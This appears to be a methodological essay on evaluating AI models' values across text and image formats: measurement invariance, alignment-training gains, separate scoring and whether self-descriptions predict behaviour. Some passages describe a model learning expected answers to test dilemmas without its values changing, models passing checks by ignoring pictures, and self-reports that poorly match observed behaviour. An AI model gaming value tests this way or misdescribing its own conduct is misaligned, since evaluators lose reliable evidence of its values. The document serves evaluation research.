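| Extending text results to agents that act on images | No basis for it | Differences between models may be larger or smaller with images | Pass marks and average levels do not carry over |
| Judging whether alignment training carries over | The gains may concern different values | The gains are on different scales | Gains may be comparable, but final levels are not |

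When intercepts are unequal, rankings stay the same only if the format affects every AI model alike. Suppose A scores 3.8 and B scores 3.6 in text. In a drawing, B notices a stranger's walking stick and A overlooks it, so B's score rises to 4.0 while A's stays at 3.8. B now ranks above A because the models perceived different things. Sühr and colleagues warn that even within one format, invariance between AI models can't be assumed, since developers train them on different data. They accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably across related tasks when all the models have the same training data, but commercial models don't meet that condition.

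Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) say that comparing averages over time requires scalar invariance. An evaluator who keeps the same typed questions avoids the format problem, although a new version of the model may still interpret them differently. Switching formats midway is riskier. Suppose a model scored 3.4 in text in March and its successor scores 3.8 in pictures in September. If the March version scores 3.7 on the same pictures, the comparable change is 0.1, not 0.4. This correction fails if the successor also reads pictures better, so the evaluator should also run the typed questions on the successor.

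**Agents that act on images.** When an agent acts on images, the raw difference between its text and image results can matter more than the explanation. A developer might require an agent to refuse at least 95% of requests to deceive a customer. If the agent refuses 98% of typed requests but 91% of those in screenshots, it fails the requirement on screenshots whether it misread them, has a different response bias or gives less weight to avoiding deception in that format. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that the number of lives had less influence on responses when dilemmas were pictured, which is reason enough to test agents on images, whatever the cause. The developer needs the explanation to fix the problem, because improving the agent's vision won't help if it already reads the screenshots correctly.

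A successful invariance test wouldn't justify the extension to agents either, unless the two latent variables also had a high correlation and similar averages.

An evaluator of alignment training compares gains, so a constant difference between intercepts cancels out. Suppose training raises the average score of a set of models from 3.0 to 3.6 in text and from 3.3 to 3.5 in pictures. The gain in pictures is a third of the gain in text. But if the loading is 0.8 in text and 0.4 in pictures, willingness rose by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 in text and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 in pictures. Two-thirds of the gain therefore carried over to pictures, twice what an evaluator who ignored the loadings would conclude.

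The calculation is wrong if training changes what the items measure. In two of the other experiments in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works*, some participants watched videos that explained the rules behind a type of visual puzzle, then took intelligence tests that included such puzzles. They did better on the puzzles than their general intelligence would predict, and invariance failed. Training an AI model on typed dilemmas could similarly teach it the expected answers to such dilemmas without changing its values. Its text score would rise while its picture score stayed the same, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that its values had changed but that the change had not reached images.

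### Repairing or separating the scores

When only a few items fail, the evaluator can drop them or free their parameters. This makes most sense if something specific is wrong with the drawings. Since either change can also remove a real effect, a good rule is to write down the suspected cause of each failure and report the results with and without the item.

If many items fail, or the cause is unclear, the formats should have separate scores. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) offers a precedent, although it covers only text. It presented 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open AI models and kept three kinds of evidence apart: ratings of single responses, choices between responses, and answers in the model's own words. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise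 comparisons. When GLM-4.7 answered in its own words, it wrote about legal options and safety. Averaging these results into one profile would have hidden the disagreement.

Chetvergov and colleagues accept a claim that spans several kinds of evidence only if it passes fixed tests. At least 80% of the answers must be usable in each of four collections of situations, and the effect must not depend on any one collection. Of the 17 configurations with enough data, 10 met the requirements for the claim that ratings predict choices, but none met them for the claim that ratings and free answers express the same values. Where too few answers were usable, the researchers recorded the relation as unmeasured rather than zero. A report on text and pictures could follow the same rules and give a joint score only for the values that pass.

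The remaining choice is to write different items for each format. A drawing made to match a sentence is often a poor picture question, and describing a photograph in words can produce laboured text. The evaluator might instead test a computer-use agent with screenshots of real inboxes and a robot with frames from its cameras. We would learn more about each job from these items, but without shared items we could not put the two scores on one scale. The evaluator could keep a small matched set for that purpose, or check how well each score predicts the same behaviour.

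### Why passing is not enough

Equal loadings and intercepts can't rule out a shift that affects all the items alike. An AI model can also pass by ignoring the pictures. If a picture accompanies a typed question and the model answers from the words alone, it will give the same answers with and without the picture, and the questionnaire will look perfectly invariant. This is a realistic worry. *MMGist* (2026) tested five AI models on questions from established visual benchmarks without the images, and they still answered 51.2% correctly on MMMU, which is supposed to require expert interpretation of images. Replacing each picture with one that should reverse the answer would show whether the model is using it.

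Good statistical results don't show that the items mean anything. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) followed up earlier studies in which nonsense questions had produced excellent psychometric results. They gave 610 people eight items with "intelligence" replaced by "gavagai", and 81.3% gave the word some meaning of their own. AI models could likewise interpret an ambiguous set of drawings consistently, but in a way the evaluator never intended.

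Even a questionnaire with clear items may fail to predict behaviour. Contreras, whose questionnaire produced reliable scores for 25 AI models, also tested whether those scores match the models' behaviour. Each model answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, giving 2,500 responses. Three AI judges rated every response for the same five tendencies as the questionnaire, such as caution and verbosity, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses.

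People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). On caution, where people and judges agreed most, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was −0.14. In its self-description, Llama 4 Maverick was slightly less cautious than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

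Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the interval included zero and the models' descriptions hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). The individual correlations are imprecise because there were only 25 models and four requests per tendency. The items also concerned typical AI behaviour rather than moral values, and were only in text. But the result rules out a strong average relationship. Unreliable human ratings explain little of the weak relationship, because correcting for them left four of the five correlations close to zero.

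If this gap extends to values, a questionnaire could pass every invariance test between text and pictures yet describe the models' behaviour poorly in both. The evaluator would need to observe behaviour directly and should be careful about who rates it. For responsiveness, a broad tendency to adapt and engage, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, so an evaluator who relied on the AI judges alone would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.
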